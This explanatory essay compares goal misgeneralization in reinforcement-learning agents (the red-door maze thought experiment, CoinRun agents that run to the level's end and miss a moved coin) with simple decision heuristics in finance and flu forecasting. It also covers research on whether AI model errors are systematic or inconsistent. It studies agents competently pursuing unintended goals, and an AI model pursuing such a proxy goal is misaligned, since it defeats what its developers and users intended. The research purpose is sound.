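An algorithm's assumptions can fail even if its method keeps working. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In training, going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might go to either. If it has learned to search for red things, a better search procedure will make it reach the wrong objects more reliably.

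*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed this kind of failure in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still competently reached the end of the level but missed the coin.

Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal on new inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which a developer or user gives the system a goal that is a poor substitute for the intended one. In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the training levels did not distinguish between reaching the coin and reaching the end. The agent failed because a cue stopped predicting the outcome, not because the user's goal changed, although the agent appeared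 from the outside to have a different goal.

The experiment does not show that the agent searched, because an agent that followed the rule "keep moving right and avoid enemies" would have behaved the same way. With either mechanism, someone who knows about this tendency can easily predict that the agent will fail by going to the end of the level wherever the coin is.

The agent that got stuck near the lava failed differently, because it did not reach any goal, right or wrong. A bag of heuristics can fail locally like this when its rules for one part of a task give poor answers and the agent stops making progress. Such failures may be harder to predict individually, but they are less likely to combine into effective action toward an unintended goal.

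Varied training made the CoinRun failure less common. In the 2021 experiments, agents were less likely to ignore the coin when more of the training levels had it in a random position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the basic experiment and then trained an agent with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. That agent could collect coins anywhere in the level. A little variation was enough, presumably because running to the end no longer earned the full reward.

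### Why simple rules can be both robust and brittle

Decision scientists recommend simple rules for unstable conditions, while machine-learning researchers warn that simple shortcuts fail when conditions change. Both can be right because the rules they study depend on different things. A rule can be robust because it requires little estimation, because the relationship it relies on lasts, or because it keeps receiving new data.

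Equal-weight portfolios are robust because they require no estimates. An investor with N assets puts 1/N of the money into each. The standard alternative, mean-variance optimization, estimates each asset's average return and risk from past data and calculates the best weights. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) compared equal weights with 14 optimizing models on seven data sets. No model was consistently better on any of three measures: return relative to risk, the risk-free return an investor would consider equally good, and the amount of trading required. Brighton and Gigerenzer report that equal weights ranked fifth, first and second out of 15 on these measures.

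A two-asset example from DeMiguel and colleagues illustrates the problem with optimizing. Both assets have a true average return of 8%, the same risk, and a correlation of 0.99, so the best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return as 9% instead of 8%, the optimized portfolio has 635% of the money in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means selling borrowed shares of the second.

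DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that basic mean-variance optimization needs more than 3,000 months of data to outperform equal weights for a portfolio of 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months for 50 assets. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. The calculation holds the true returns and risks fixed, so the advantage of equal weights comes from low variance and would exist even in a stable market. A changing market makes the problem worse, because the older figures in 250 years of data may no longer apply.

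Gelmini and Uberti (2024) replicated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and found that equal weights are still hard to beat. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* explains their success and proposes a way to improve on them.

Flu forecasts are a more direct test of changing conditions. Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were flu-related. Its first version combined 45 variables that its engineers selected from 50 million search queries. After it missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, Google expanded it to about 160 variables. The new version overestimated the share of flu-related visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

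Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google's estimates with a rule that uses one data point, predicting that this week's share will equal last week's. They used every week for which the estimates were available, from March 2007 to August 2015. The table also includes an equally simple rule that copies the figure from a year earlier.

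| Method | Relationship it depends on | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's figure | Flu changes little from week to week | 0.20 |
| Google Flu Trends | Searches reflect illness | 0.38 |
| Figure from a year earlier | Flu seasons resemble each other | 0.73 |

These errors were calculated with the final official figures, which include any revisions health authorities made after the week was over. With the figures as first published, the error was 0.27 points for the one-data-point rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends. A regression that used the same single data point had an error of 0.24.

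Katsikopoulos and colleagues explain the result with what they call the unstable-world principle: simple heuristics tend to work well when the future may differ unpredictably from the past, and complex algorithms tend to work well when conditions are stable. But the rule that copies last year's figure, which is also simple, did worst.

Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argues that adaptability is the important property. Suppose flu accounts for 2% of doctor visits for a long time, then rises to 5% and stays there. The rule that copies last week's figure is wrong by 3 percentage points once and then adjusts. A model that always predicts the old average is just as simple, but it is wrong by 3 points every week. A complex model can also be adaptable if its designers give it a way to adjust.

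The rule adapts to change by repeating last week's figure, but this also carries that figure's random noise into the next forecast. During rapid growth, the rule forecasts too few cases. If cases double every week, its forecast is always half the true number.

Google Flu Trends was complex, but it was much like a machine-learning shortcut. It depended on a link between searches and illness, which Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest weakened when news reports led healthy people to search for flu. Digit counting also depends on such a link, in its case with differences in length. A trained network with fixed weights keeps using a link after it breaks, while the one-data-point rule gets the previous week's correct answer before each new forecast.

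The two fields also compare simple rules against different alternatives. Picking the larger of two numbers has an exact solution, so any shortcut that sometimes guesses must do worse. Nobody has an exact procedure for forecasting flu or share prices, so a simple rule only has to make smaller errors than the other available methods. Decision scientists would explain both results by ecological rationality, which Wang and colleagues describe as the fit between a heuristic and the structure of its environment.

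### Systematic and inconsistent errors

A model's errors can also show how predictable it is. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, anyone who has seen the error once can expect it again. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures this by splitting a model's errors into bias and variance. Variance here comes from the same model's repeated attempts at the same task, sometimes with different examples in the prompt, whereas in decision science it comes from fitting a method to different samples.

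The paper's main measure is error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if all the error is systematic and 1 if all of it is inconsistent. The table shows the calculation for one multiple-choice question, based on squared differences between the model's answers and the correct one. Two other versions of the measure gave similar overall results.

| Answers over many attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
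|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% correct, 40% one wrong option | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| 90% correct, 10% one wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Four options equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Under this measure, a rare failure can look mostly inconsistent even if it always goes in the same direction. In the third row, the model chooses the same option whenever it is wrong, yet 90% of its error counts as variance because it is usually right.

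Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors became more inconsistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were much more inconsistent in attempts longer than the median than in shorter ones, although accuracy was similar.

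Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both the easy and the hardest general-knowledge questions. On the easy questions, the errors they did make were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were more inconsistent or about as inconsistent, but this trend was noisy.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models learn the right target before they learn to follow it steadily over many steps. The reverse happened in CoinRun, where the agent competently pursued the wrong target.

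Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems work on complex tasks, their failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The tests give only limited support for this, because their targets were clear and not meaningfully misspecified. The researchers also used models from 2025 and did not study goal misgeneralization. They expect systematic error to dominate if the training objective is badly chosen and models become very capable.

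Averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to their number but left bias unchanged. Averaging helps with answering questions, but often not with taking actions, because an agent can't always undo an action and try again.

Error-incoherence also doesn't distinguish a bag of heuristics from an algorithm. Without random sampling, a network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same input every time, however many heuristics it contains. A bag of heuristics behaves irregularly when the input changes slightly, so a test for it has to vary the questions as well as repeat them.

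### Reliability on simple questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues did both in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). They tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants that require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. They averaged 86% on the strictest measure, which is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it attempts each of the four variants in a family four times.

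Part of this drop follows from requiring all 16 attempts in a family to be right. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. If it instead always failed on a random 3% of questions and always succeeded on the rest, it would get all 16 right 89% of the time. The actual average of 86% is closer to the second figure, so the best models' errors must be concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

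Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail its variants. The 12 best models each failed just one of the four questions in 61% to 85% of the families where they made any error. Different models also tended to fail the same variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same variant, which had 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined.

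A bag of heuristics could produce local failures like these if its rules did not cover one variant, but so could a general algorithm that received the wrong input. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and many involved partly hidden objects. A model that misses a hidden key will give the wrong total even if it correctly counts the keys it detects.

The effect of extra reasoning fits this second explanation for some tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned more, its score on the strictest measure rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. More reasoning can correct a slip in a calculation, but it may not recover a detail the model missed in the image. The improvement on mathematical questions does not show which method the model used, since extra steps could help it carry out an algorithm or combine more heuristics.

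Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had gotten wrong, so the error rates do not apply to simple questions in general. The test also does not show how any question differs from a model's training data.

The clearest sign of shortcuts comes from about 8% of the wrong answers, in which the model accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle after the researchers had changed the key detail. A model that used a shortcut of matching questions to familiar puzzles would get the changed puzzles wrong by giving the standard solution. To confirm that the model uses this shortcut, researchers would need to change the same detail in many puzzles and check whether it keeps giving the standard solution, or find the matching process inside the network.
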